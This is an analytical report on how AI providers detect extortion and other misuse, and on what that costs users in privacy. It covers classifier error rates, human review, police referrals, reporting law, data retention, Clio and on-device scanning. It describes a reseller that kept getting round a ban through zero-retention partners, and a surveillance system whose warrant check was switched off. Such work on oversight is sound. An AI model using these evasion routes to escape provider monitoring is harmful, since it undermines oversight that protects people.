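Anthropic has published error rates for its classifiers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These rates don't directly measure extortion detection, but they show what a large company can achieve on real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newest system flagged 0.05 per cent of traffic in a trial, compared with 0.38 per cent for the previous version.

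The newer system works in two stages, as in the example. A check that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that uses more. The first check can raise many false alarms because the system refuses nothing based on that check alone. In an earlier two-stage version, about 10 per cent of traffic went on to the second classifier.

A rate of 0.05 per cent is a tenth of the 0.5 per cent in the example, but it is measured per exchange rather than per account. If false alarms occurred at random, somebody who had 1,000 exchanges with the model would have a 39 per cent chance of at least one. A provider that banned people after a single flag would therefore wrongly ban a much larger share of its users than 0.05 per cent.

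False alarms are also unevenly distributed among users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes the older system, reports a false-positive rate of 1.5 per cent on general chemistry questions and 26 per cent on expert ones. Victims and moderators are in the same position with an extortion detector, because they discuss extortion for legitimate reasons. If one account in a hundred belonged to a victim or moderator and the detector wrongly flagged 26 per cent of them, they would account for about 2,600 of the 5,000 false alarms.

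Larger classifiers made fewer mistakes on the chemistry questions, but they would probably help less with extortion. A chemistry question contains most of what an expert needs to judge it, whereas a debt letter doesn't show whether the debt exists.

The companies' general transparency documents are much less informative. OpenAI's report under EU law for 2024 has a section on accuracy and the "possible rate of error", but the section gives no error rate. It says that trained staff typically judge violations that can lead to the loss of an account, and that a new moderation model scored 42 per cent better on a measure combining precision with the share of violations caught. The report does not give the starting score, so the improvement does not show how many innocent users the model flags. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* mentions safeguards against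 wrong decisions but gives no error rate, and leaves the figures to separate data tables.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports appeals but no false-positive rate. The company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, about 3 per cent of appeals and 0.1 per cent of bans.

Neither percentage is an error rate, because many innocent people never appeal and many guilty ones do. The total also covers every kind of violation, including use from countries that Anthropic doesn't serve. Anthropic decides the appeals itself, which may matter a good deal. RTÉ's *Nudity, bullying and hate speech among complaints to social media appeals body* reports that an independent body in Dublin ruled for the user in more than three-quarters of its decisions about platforms such as Facebook and TikTok. Users choose which cases to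 take there, so the platforms' error rate is surely much lower. An independent review of a sample of bans, including ones that nobody appealed, would show how often AI companies ban people wrongly, but neither company has published one.

### Who reviews a flag

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company flags and reviews accounts and conversations. Classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching and blocklists flag an account or conversation. Trained staff then review it alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation or send the case for a deeper investigation. A user who loses access can appeal, and a person reviews the appeal.

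Staff time limits human review. At ten minutes each, the 5,090 flagged accounts in the example would take about 850 hours to review. At the same error rates, a service with 500 million accounts would need more than 200 people working for a year to review every flagged account once. A large provider therefore has to add another automatic check before human review, or set the detector to flag fewer accounts and miss more extortionists.

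Anthropic banned an average of almost 8,000 accounts a day in the second half of 2025. OpenAI disrupted and publicly reported just over 40 networks in the 20 months to October 2025. The companies count different things, but most bans clearly can't follow an investigation as thorough as those in the published cases. According to the 2024 EU report, OpenAI's systems automatically track each account's violations, send warnings and can close the account after repeated misuse.

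### What a flag can lead to

Refusing a request does the least harm of any response when it is a mistake. A novelist can reword the request or write the scene unaided, but a frightened 15-year-old who pastes in a threat and is refused may not ask anyone else for help. A model can avoid most of this harm by declining to write threats while still helping people who have received them.

Closer monitoring reduces an innocent user's privacy but lets them keep their account. Its main risk is delay. Financial sextortion can be over in hours, so a provider that spends a week confirming its suspicion may identify the extorter only after the victim has paid.

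Someone wrongly banned can lose their saved conversations and a tool they use for work. If the account belongs to a business, its app may stop working for all its customers. Banning everyone still flagged after the closer check in the example would remove 72 extorters and 100 innocent people, which would be hard to defend unless a person reviewed each account first. Even a correct ban has limited effect because determined offenders open new accounts, and it does little for existing victims because the extorter still has their pictures or files.

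Sharing information with other companies can stop an extorter in places the provider can't see. OpenAI says that it and Meta, which owns WhatsApp, have each shared information about scammers that led to further investigations and enforcement. OpenAI has not published whether the information it shared about the Cambodian network affected any innocent people, or how many.

If one company shares wrong information about a person, several others can come to suspect them. The person may lose accounts on services where they did nothing unusual, and can't contest evidence they don't know about. The best protection is for the receiving company to treat the information as a reason to investigate and to act only on what it finds in its own records. This matters most for weak links such as a shared network address.

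A mistaken police report can do the most damage. Officers may question a novelist or seize a security worker's computers, and the person may never learn why. A provider should therefore be slower to report a user than to ban one, unless it has found a victim who is still at risk. Police can help an extortion victim in ways no provider can, such as by tracing a payment, warning other targets and arresting the extorter. When a victim is still at risk, a report may be worth making even on weaker evidence, because an officer can check on someone's safety without accusing anybody.

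### What providers must report

US law (18 USC 2258A), as NCMEC describes it, requires companies that become aware of suspected child sexual abuse material to report it. The REPORT Act extended this duty to child sex trafficking and enticement. A provider that discovers a user blackmailing a 15-year-old for nude pictures therefore has to report it.

Nothing on that list concerns adult victims. A provider that discovers a user blackmailing a 30-year-old, or demanding a ransom from a hospital, may be able to tell the police, but this law doesn't require it to. The gap is large, since people in their twenties sent the FBI about twice as many sextortion submissions in 2025 as people under 20 did. The law is also hard to apply, because a request to translate a message to "Emma" doesn't show whether Emma is 15 or 25.

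EU law comes somewhat closer to covering adults. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to alert the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, whatever the victim's age. A ransom demand that threatens violence might qualify, but one that threatens to publish a company's files probably would not. It is also debatable whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosting.

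AI companies already report on a large scale. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC's CyberTipline in the first half of 2026, up from about 75,000 a year earlier, according to a New York Times figure cited by Pfefferkorn. Anthropic reported 5,005 pieces of content to NCMEC in the second half of 2025. These totals can't show which service attracts more offenders, because the companies differ in size and products, and OpenAI says it may file several reports about one user or file.

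In 2025, more than 10 per cent of industry reports contained too little information for NCMEC to work out where the offence had happened, so it could not refer them to a particular police force. NCMEC names 12 companies that had this problem in more than half of their reports. Four of them are AI businesses: Amazon AI Services, Character Technologies, Invoke AI and xAI. It says that Amazon's and xAI's reports improved markedly in early 2026.

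Checking each item before reporting it would prevent many useless reports. According to OpenAI's 2024 EU report, when a classifier flags possible abuse imagery, the company temporarily removes the file and a moderator reviews it before anything is reported. Without that step, Amazon reported large numbers of false matches from its training data.

### When providers contact the police

Outside child protection, providers mostly write their own reporting rules, and OpenAI's concern violence. In its 2025 statement *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI said that it "may refer" a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI did not refer people at risk of harming themselves, citing their privacy.

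That rule came under scrutiny after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Police allege that the 18-year-old suspect killed eight people, wounded about 25 others and then took her own life. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

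O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automatic system had detected the account, but human reviewers decided against referring it because they saw no credible and imminent planning. After the police released the suspect's name, OpenAI found that she had used a second account, which its system for spotting returning offenders had missed.

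The letter says that OpenAI would have referred the account under its newer criteria. Reviewers no longer need to see a user discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI had begun those changes several months before the letter, so the shooting did not cause all of them, but it also led to new promises, including direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of people who return after a ban.

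By April 2026, OpenAI's rule was that it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". This is firmer than "may refer", and the looser criteria should catch more people who are planning violence, but they will also catch more people who are not. The number of additional false alarms depends on how many accounts resembled the suspect's in June 2025 and never led to violence, which OpenAI has not published.

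Legal pressure pushes companies to report more. British Columbia has sued OpenAI for failing to notify the authorities, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. A company that fails to report a killer may be sued, whereas a mistaken report will probably be known only to the police and the person they visit. Companies may therefore report weak cases to protect themselves, and each one takes police time away from stronger cases.

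It is unclear how OpenAI's rule applies to extortion, because a virtual kidnapper threatens violence without intending any and a sextorter threatens to embarrass someone. NCMEC knows of at least three dozen teenage boys in the United States who died by suicide after financial sextortion. A reviewer who looks only for planned violence would miss that danger. OpenAI could reasonably extend its rule to cases where a user appears to be extorting an identifiable person, particularly a child, even if the user doesn't mention violence.

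The company can already go beyond its violence rule, as it did when it passed signals about the Cambodian network to the authorities. Anthropic's transparency page explains how it handles police requests for data, but gives no rule for contacting the police on its own initiative.

In the February letter, OpenAI also committed to transparency about its reports to the police. Its transparency page for the first half of 2026 lists 794 government requests for user data, including 28 emergency requests, but not the number of users OpenAI referred to the police on its own initiative.

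## The privacy cost of detection

Before a provider reports a user to the police, a program or a person reads something the user wrote or uploaded. Most of the people who lose privacy this way are innocent, because almost everyone a provider checks is innocent. How much privacy they lose depends on what the provider reads, who sees it, how long the company keeps it, what else the company can link to it, and who can demand it later.

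The actions that follow from reading a user's data can matter more than the reading itself. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen groin for a doctor, and his phone copied the pictures to Google's cloud. Kashmir Hill of the New York Times reported the following year that Google's software flagged the pictures, a reviewer treated them as abuse imagery, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police then got a warrant for his searches, location history, messages and files. They concluded that he had committed no crime, but Google did not restore the account. The case did not involve a chatbot, but a chatbot account can hold equally private material.

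The table compares the main ways of detecting extortion using the same questions. It shows the data each method needs, though a company may keep more.

| | Hash match | Live classifier | Account history | Identity check | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it reads | A fingerprint of each uploaded file | Each request and reply | Weeks of requests, logins and payments | An identity document, often a face | The flagged item and what surrounds it |
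| Who sees it | Software | Software | Software, then staff in the worst cases | The provider or a contractor | Trained staff |
| How long it has to last | Matches only | Scores and flagged text | As long as the period compared | Until the check is done | As long as the case is open |
| What it links to | The uploader's account | The user's account | Other accounts with the same email or proxy | A legal name | Anything the reviewer may open |
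| Who could demand it later | Police, after a report | Courts and police | Courts and police, for the whole period | Police who want a name | Courts and police, notes included |
| Extortion it catches | Known abuse images, reposted fakes | Ransom notes, requests to undress someone | Gangs with many personas, work split into pieces | Resellers, some returning offenders | Little by itself; it confirms or clears flags |

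A provider can recognize a request to undress somebody in a photo from a single exchange, so it can refuse without keeping any data. A sextorter who asks for translations may be detectable only when someone compares weeks of activity. The case for keeping long histories is therefore much weaker for an image generator than for a chatbot.

Identity checks link a user's legal name to everything else in the account, so they are more intrusive than they seem, even though they don't involve reading conversations. For a teenager who has told a chatbot about a nude picture, they may be the most serious intrusion in the table.

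### What providers keep

People with a personal account decide how long providers keep most of their chats. Anthropic promises in *How long do you store my data?* to remove a deleted chat from its storage within 30 days. OpenAI makes the same promise for ChatGPT unless legal or security reasons prevent it, and its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* applies similar terms to files in projects.

Anthropic's statements about how long it keeps business customers' data do not quite agree. Its help article *How long do you store my organization’s data?* said in June 2026 that the company deletes API prompts and replies within 30 days. Its technical documentation, *API and data retention*, said in December that the company does not keep them by default, except those sent to its most capable models. A hospital that needs to know which applies should get the answer written into its contract.

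| Customer | Ordinary conversations | What the company may keep longer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, personal plans | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Flagged text for 2 years, safety scores for 7 |
| Claude, API | Up to 30 days, or not at all for most models | Flagged text for 2 years, safety scores for 7 |
| Claude, API with zero data retention | Not stored | Flagged text for 2 years, classifier results |
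| ChatGPT, personal plans | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Whatever security or the law requires |
| OpenAI, API with zero data retention | Not stored | Images of suspected child abuse |

An automatic flag starts Anthropic's two-year retention period, even if nobody has found that the user did anything wrong. In the earlier example, about 5,000 of the 5,090 flagged accounts belonged to innocent people. A rule like Anthropic's would let a company keep those 5,000 people's flagged conversations for two years, including those of victims who had pasted in a threat. Anthropic's published rule makes no exception for chats that a reviewer later clears.

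A model provider can keep the misuse scores it gives a text for five years after deleting the text itself. A novelist's blackmail scene might leave a high extortion score on record, and once the scene was deleted, nobody at the company could check what had caused the score.

Limits on who can read the data matter as much as the time limits. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, none of its staff can by default read the conversations it keeps from its most capable models. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled route, for example after an automatic flag, and a log they cannot alter records each access. The log should deter snooping, but it does little for a user who was flagged by mistake, because the reviewer had permission to look.

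Courts can also override a provider's promise to delete chats. In 2025, during a copyright case brought by the New York Times, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted. VentureBeat reported that the company had been saving deleted and temporary chats since May, which angered users who had no part in the lawsuit. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an "AI privilege" like the one that protects conversations with a lawyer. The duty to save new chats ended that September, but the court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

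Stored conversations can become leverage for data extortion. In 2020 an extorter who held the therapy records of the Finnish clinic Vastaamo demanded money from the clinic and then from individual patients, threatening to publish what they had told their therapists. A store of flagged chats kept to catch sextorters would contain similar confessions from their victims. Because a thief would need to find only that one store, providers have a strong reason to keep it small and delete it early.

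### Zero data retention

Under zero data retention, the provider processes a request and returns the reply without storing either. This arrangement is a contract for approved business customers, and The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that it has never applied to personal ChatGPT plans.

Many businesses could not use a model without zero data retention. A law firm has promised its clients confidentiality, and a bank has to account for every company that holds its customers' data. Zero data retention also protects them from events that a policy cannot prevent, such as the court order against OpenAI. The order did not affect customers with this arrangement, because OpenAI had none of their data to preserve.

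Providers still keep some data under zero data retention contracts. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers and may keep flagged conversations. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company keeps images flagged as possible child abuse material so that staff can review and report them. A live classifier can still catch a ransom note, but the provider can no longer compare today's request with last week's.

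Dishonest customers can exploit that loss. The platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude used a zero-retention service to hide the content of their requests. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found the platform after a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. After the ban, the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners with zero-retention contracts.

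Anthropic concluded that safe access to advanced biology requires retaining some data and checking who the users are. The case is evidence that a reseller can hide its customers behind a zero-retention contract. It did not involve extortion, and Anthropic does not claim in its report that the scientists intended harm. A reseller serving extorters could hide them in the same way, but Anthropic has not described one that did.

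Anthropic had already tightened its rules before publishing the case. Since 9 June 2026 it has required 30 days' data retention for its most capable models, even for customers who otherwise have zero retention. It lists data extortion among the kinds of misuse that software can detect only by looking across many requests. The criminal in the GTG-2002 case attacked organisations for about a month, so a 30-day window would have held most of the evidence. Sextortion of a single victim is often much quicker. Thirty days is therefore a reasonable answer to the problem Anthropic describes, but that problem does not justify keeping ordinary conversations for longer.

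This arrangement doesn't affect a sextorter with a personal ChatGPT account, but it matters when extorters use an app whose developer has it. OpenAI makes those developers responsible for making sure their users follow its rules and for meeting any legal duty to moderate or report. It also tells developers when it sees one of their users trying to make or upload child abuse material, and bans the developer if the problem persists. A careful developer can police its users well because it knows them, but a company with three employees and a translation app is unlikely to have anyone looking for sextortion.

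### Monitoring without the provider's staff

Many of Anthropic's customers understood the reasons for the 30-day rule but found it hard to accept, especially in regulated industries. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the compromise it designed with more than 100 of them. The customer can store the activity data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyses a moving window of recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials, and sends any warning to the customer, whose staff investigate. By December the technical documentation listed this as one of three arrangements for businesses.

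The design suits the thefts that data extortionists commit. If someone steals a hospital's API key and uses it to attack other organisations, the warning reaches the people who can cancel the key. But they have to be watching for it, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer now has to staff the alert queue.

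A system that sends warnings to the customer works badly when the customer is the problem. A reseller with extorters among its clients would receive warnings about the people who pay it. Anthropic offers the system only to eligible organisations, which should keep out most resellers, but the researchers' platform reached Claude through partners that already had approved contracts.

OpenAI's version, previewed in August 2026 as Private Safety Processing, leaves the provider with more power. Automatic systems compare related requests, and the content stays on the customer's or OpenAI's machines, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI's staff see the category and severity of an alert and can act on the account without reading the content. This deals better with a dishonest reseller, but an innocent customer may have to show OpenAI private data to get a ban reversed. OpenAI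 says customers can choose to share information when they appeal.

Neither company has said that its system looks for sextortion. Anthropic says its system targets cyberattacks, biological weapons and stolen credentials, while OpenAI refers more generally to coordinated accounts and threats disguised as routine research.

### Looking at groups instead of people

A company can also learn what its users are doing without looking at any of them individually. Anthropic published a system for this in December 2024 called Clio, described by Tamkin, McCain and colleagues in *Clio: Privacy-Preserving Insights into Real-World AI Use*. It works in four steps:

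1. A model reads each conversation and writes a short summary, with instructions to leave out names and other private details.
2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups similar summaries together.
3. A model gives each group a title and description, again without private details. The system discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations.
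4. It arranges the remaining groups under broader headings, and analysts see only these.

In a test on artificial chats with known topics, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94 per cent accuracy. This is good evidence that it can describe what people use a model for, but the test did not measure whether it can find criminals.

Clio could reveal schemes that a provider wasn't looking for. If hundreds of accounts began asking for letters from an invented tax police, Clio would show the requests as a new group, even though no classifier had learned to recognise the letters. Clio could also show how many people were asking what to do about a threat to share their pictures, which could help the provider improve its model's advice.

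A system that reports only on groups of accounts cannot name an offender, and several of its privacy protections also protect offenders. If it hides any group with fewer than 50 accounts, for example, a gang with 12 accounts would never appear, however distinctive its requests. Sextorters could also be missed, because a summary such as "translates a flirtatious message into Portuguese" would group them with thousands of people who are simply dating.

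To ban anyone, the company has to trace the group back to the accounts in it. Anthropic did this in 2024, when Clio revealed a network of accounts producing spam. Their conversations broke the rules only when taken together, and Anthropic removed the accounts. Once a company allows this, the method is no longer anonymous for the people in the group, some of whom may be there by mistake. Re-identification is easier to defend if the company limits it to serious harms and to groups that consist mostly of offenders. A group labelled "threats to share intimate images" would probably contain more victims than extorters, and so fail the second condition.

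Anthropic's other summarising method, which reviewers use to judge one user's activity, lacks this protection because it links each summary to an account.

### Checks on the user's own device

Running the check on the user's phone or computer also avoids a large store of conversations. The objections to this depend on whether the device sends its findings to anyone else.

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan for iPhones to compare photos with fingerprints of known abuse images before uploading them to its cloud. Apple would learn nothing about the matches until an account had about 30, and a person would then review them. Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging an account at one in a trillion per year.

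Security researchers objected more to the principle than to the error rate. The phone would check its owner's pictures, and only Apple's promise would prevent a government from adding other pictures to the list. Within weeks of the announcement, researchers had also extracted the fingerprinting software from an iPhone and made two different images with the same fingerprint. In theory, someone could then send an innocent person a harmless-looking picture that would count as a match. Apple paused the plan, then abandoned it in December 2022. Hash matching would have missed most sextortion anyway, because a picture the victim has just taken is not on any list.

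A device that warns only its owner raises few of these objections. Apple's phones can blur nude pictures on a child's device and warn the child before they send one, without telling Apple. That is the most important moment to interrupt financial sextortion. Some Google phones can analyse a call as it happens and warn of a likely scam, though the feature is off by default. In principle, phones could do the same for ransom calls. Neither kind of warning helps someone whose extorter made a fake from a profile photo.

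Local checks are also much better at protecting people who want them than at restraining people who don't. A parent who wants warnings will leave them on, but an extorter running an open-weight image model on a laptop can remove any built-in filter. A law requiring such filters would therefore mostly affect people who were not going to misuse the model.

### When a company's search becomes the government's

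In the United States, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches restricts the government, not companies. A provider that scans uploads for its own reasons can pass what it finds to the police, who do not need a warrant to look again at what the company has already examined. If the government made the company search, a court can treat the company as the government's agent and apply the ban to its search.

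Congress has written its laws to avoid this problem. The statute that requires companies to report child abuse material also states that it does not require them to look for it. If Congress ordered chatbot companies to scan every conversation for sextortion, defendants could argue that each scan was a warrantless government search, and courts might throw out some of the evidence.

Courts have also limited how much the police can open. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's filter had matched one picture attached to an email. NCMEC opened the email and three other attachments. A federal appeals court held that NCMEC was acting for the government and had looked at more than AOL had. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google had matched four images by fingerprint, but no employee had opened them. Another appeals court held that an officer needed a warrant to open them. Two other appeals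 courts have ruled the opposite way on similar facts, so whether police need a warrant depends on where the case is heard.

Although the *Wilson* ruling was intended to protect people from the state, it gives companies a reason to have an employee look at every match before reporting it. That would stop errors like Amazon's from reaching the police, but a stranger would see the picture. Companies probably have a stronger reason to review flagged chats, because a matching fingerprint identifies a file that somebody has already examined, whereas a classifier's flag is a guess about words that only the user has read.

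### European rules

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), providers also need a legal basis to process personal data, even if no government is involved. Providers that look for abuse often rely on their "legitimate interests", which means showing that the processing is necessary and that the user's interests do not outweigh the provider's. Reading a flagged conversation is easier to defend on this basis than keeping everyone's history in case it becomes useful.

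The GDPR gives stronger protection to information about a person's sex life, and sextortion victims' chats contain a lot of it. It also restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects, which may include some account bans. As in the United States, a safeguard for the user can require an employee to read the conversation.

The ePrivacy Directive gives messages between people further protection. From 2021, a temporary exemption let messaging and email services voluntarily scan them for child abuse material and grooming. The exemption lapsed in April 2026 because the EU's institutions had not agreed on an extension. The European Parliament had rejected one that did not involve judges, according to Telecompaper's *European Parliament wants encrypted comms excluded in new ePrivacy derogation proposal*. Parliament later accepted that court approval would be hard to require in such cases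 and asked only that encrypted messages be excluded.

National governments moved in June to revive the ePrivacy exemption, a step that Euronews' *EU countries consider risky move to revive message-scanning regime* (2026) said could backfire. The exemption returned on 23 July, and CP24's *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers* (2026) confirms that it does not cover encrypted messaging services. The new version runs until 8 April 2028 (Euronews, *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, 2026; Telecompaper, *EU reinstates ePrivacy derogation to allow online checks*). Negotiations on a permanent law continue.

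The exemption probably matters little to a company that runs a chatbot, because a conversation with a model is not a message between two people. It matters to the services that carry extorters' threats, but it leaves large gaps. It does not reach an extorter who moves a boy to an encrypted app, or one who extorts adults.

### The argument over monitoring

Victims' advocates emphasize how severe and quick the harm is. NCMEC knows of dozens of boys who killed themselves after financial sextortion, some within hours of the first threat. In a statement published with OpenAI's child safety blueprint, a supporter of the plan says generative AI is accelerating online child sexual exploitation "in deeply troubling ways". By the time a child or a messaging service reports a threat, the extorter already has the picture. A model provider may be the only company that could notice a scheme before the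 victim does, when it could be stopped without harm to anyone.

Supporters of scanning can also point out that the provider already has the data. It stores chats so that users can return to them and, with permission, trains on them for years. Scanning those chats for blackmail adds a small intrusion to a large one that users have accepted. It is hard to explain to a parent why a company may study a conversation to improve its product but not to check whether the user is extorting their son.

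The best argument for detection, and one that is close to decisive for image generators, is that it must also take into account the privacy of the person pictured. When someone uploads a classmate's photo to make a nude, the classmate loses the most privacy, despite never having agreed to the service's terms or known that it exists.

Privacy advocates reply that victims use chatbots too. A boy who cannot tell his parents he is being extorted may tell a chatbot, partly because he thinks no one is listening. If he learns that staff may read flagged chats and call the police, he may keep it to himself, and then no one, including the provider, can help him.

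*It's Only a Computer* (2014) offers some experimental support for this. Lucas, Gratch and colleagues had 239 adults talk to an animated interviewer on a screen. Some believed that a person was controlling it, and others that it was automatic. Those who thought it was automatic said they were less afraid to disclose things about themselves, and they showed more sadness. The participants were in a laboratory in the early 2010s, discussing their health rather than a crime, but the experiment isolates the belief that a person may be listening, which is what monitoring changes.

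The best-known evidence from outside the laboratory is Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016), which tracked traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the extent of US government surveillance in June 2013. Views fell by roughly 20 to 30 per cent, depending on how the drop is measured, although reading the articles was legal. The study cannot show who stopped reading or why, and people may fear a spy agency more than a chatbot company. No study appears to have tested whether sextortion victims confide less once they know that a company may review their chats. This is the most important unknown in this dispute, and a provider could investigate it by varying what it tells users about review and counting how many ask for help.

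The other main objection is that tools built for one crime spread to others. Companies first used shared lists of fingerprints against child abuse images. In 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared list for terrorist material, a category that is harder to define and easier to broaden. But the technique later spread to StopNCII, which lets adults block intimate pictures of themselves, including pictures an extorter is threatening to post. This spread is therefore not always bad, and the objection is strongest where nobody outside the company can see what is on the list.

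Software that reads conversations could be extended to many more uses than a list of fingerprints. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a consultant who used Claude to help build a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. A language model in the system writes a dossier on any phone number, and at the consultant's request, the warrant check for these dossiers was switched off by default. The system was not built to catch extorters, but it shows that the main difference between a model that summarises an account for a safety team and one that summarises a citizen for the police is a legal check that somebody can turn off.

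The EU's exemption is a fair test of whether limits hold, and its limits on what companies can look for have held better than its time limit. It covers only child sexual abuse, and the 2026 version is narrower than earlier ones because it leaves out encrypted services. But the measure was meant to last three years, and by 2028 it will have been in force for most of seven years.

Much of the disagreement disappears when each kind of checking is considered separately. A model can refuse to undress a stranger's photo without anyone's records being kept. Live classifiers that block requests to write threats do little harm, provided people who have received a threat can still get help. The hard question is whether to keep and compare everyone's conversations to find the few sextorters who use a chatbot to flirt. The published evidence does not yet support doing this for longer than a few weeks,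 because no provider has shown how many sextorters it catches, and the base-rate arithmetic suggests that most of the people it exposes would be innocent.

Providers could protect victims' privacy better now by deleting a flagged chat as soon as a reviewer finds that it came from someone being extorted, instead of keeping it for two years. They should ask the victim first, because the threat pasted into the chat may be the only copy of the evidence.
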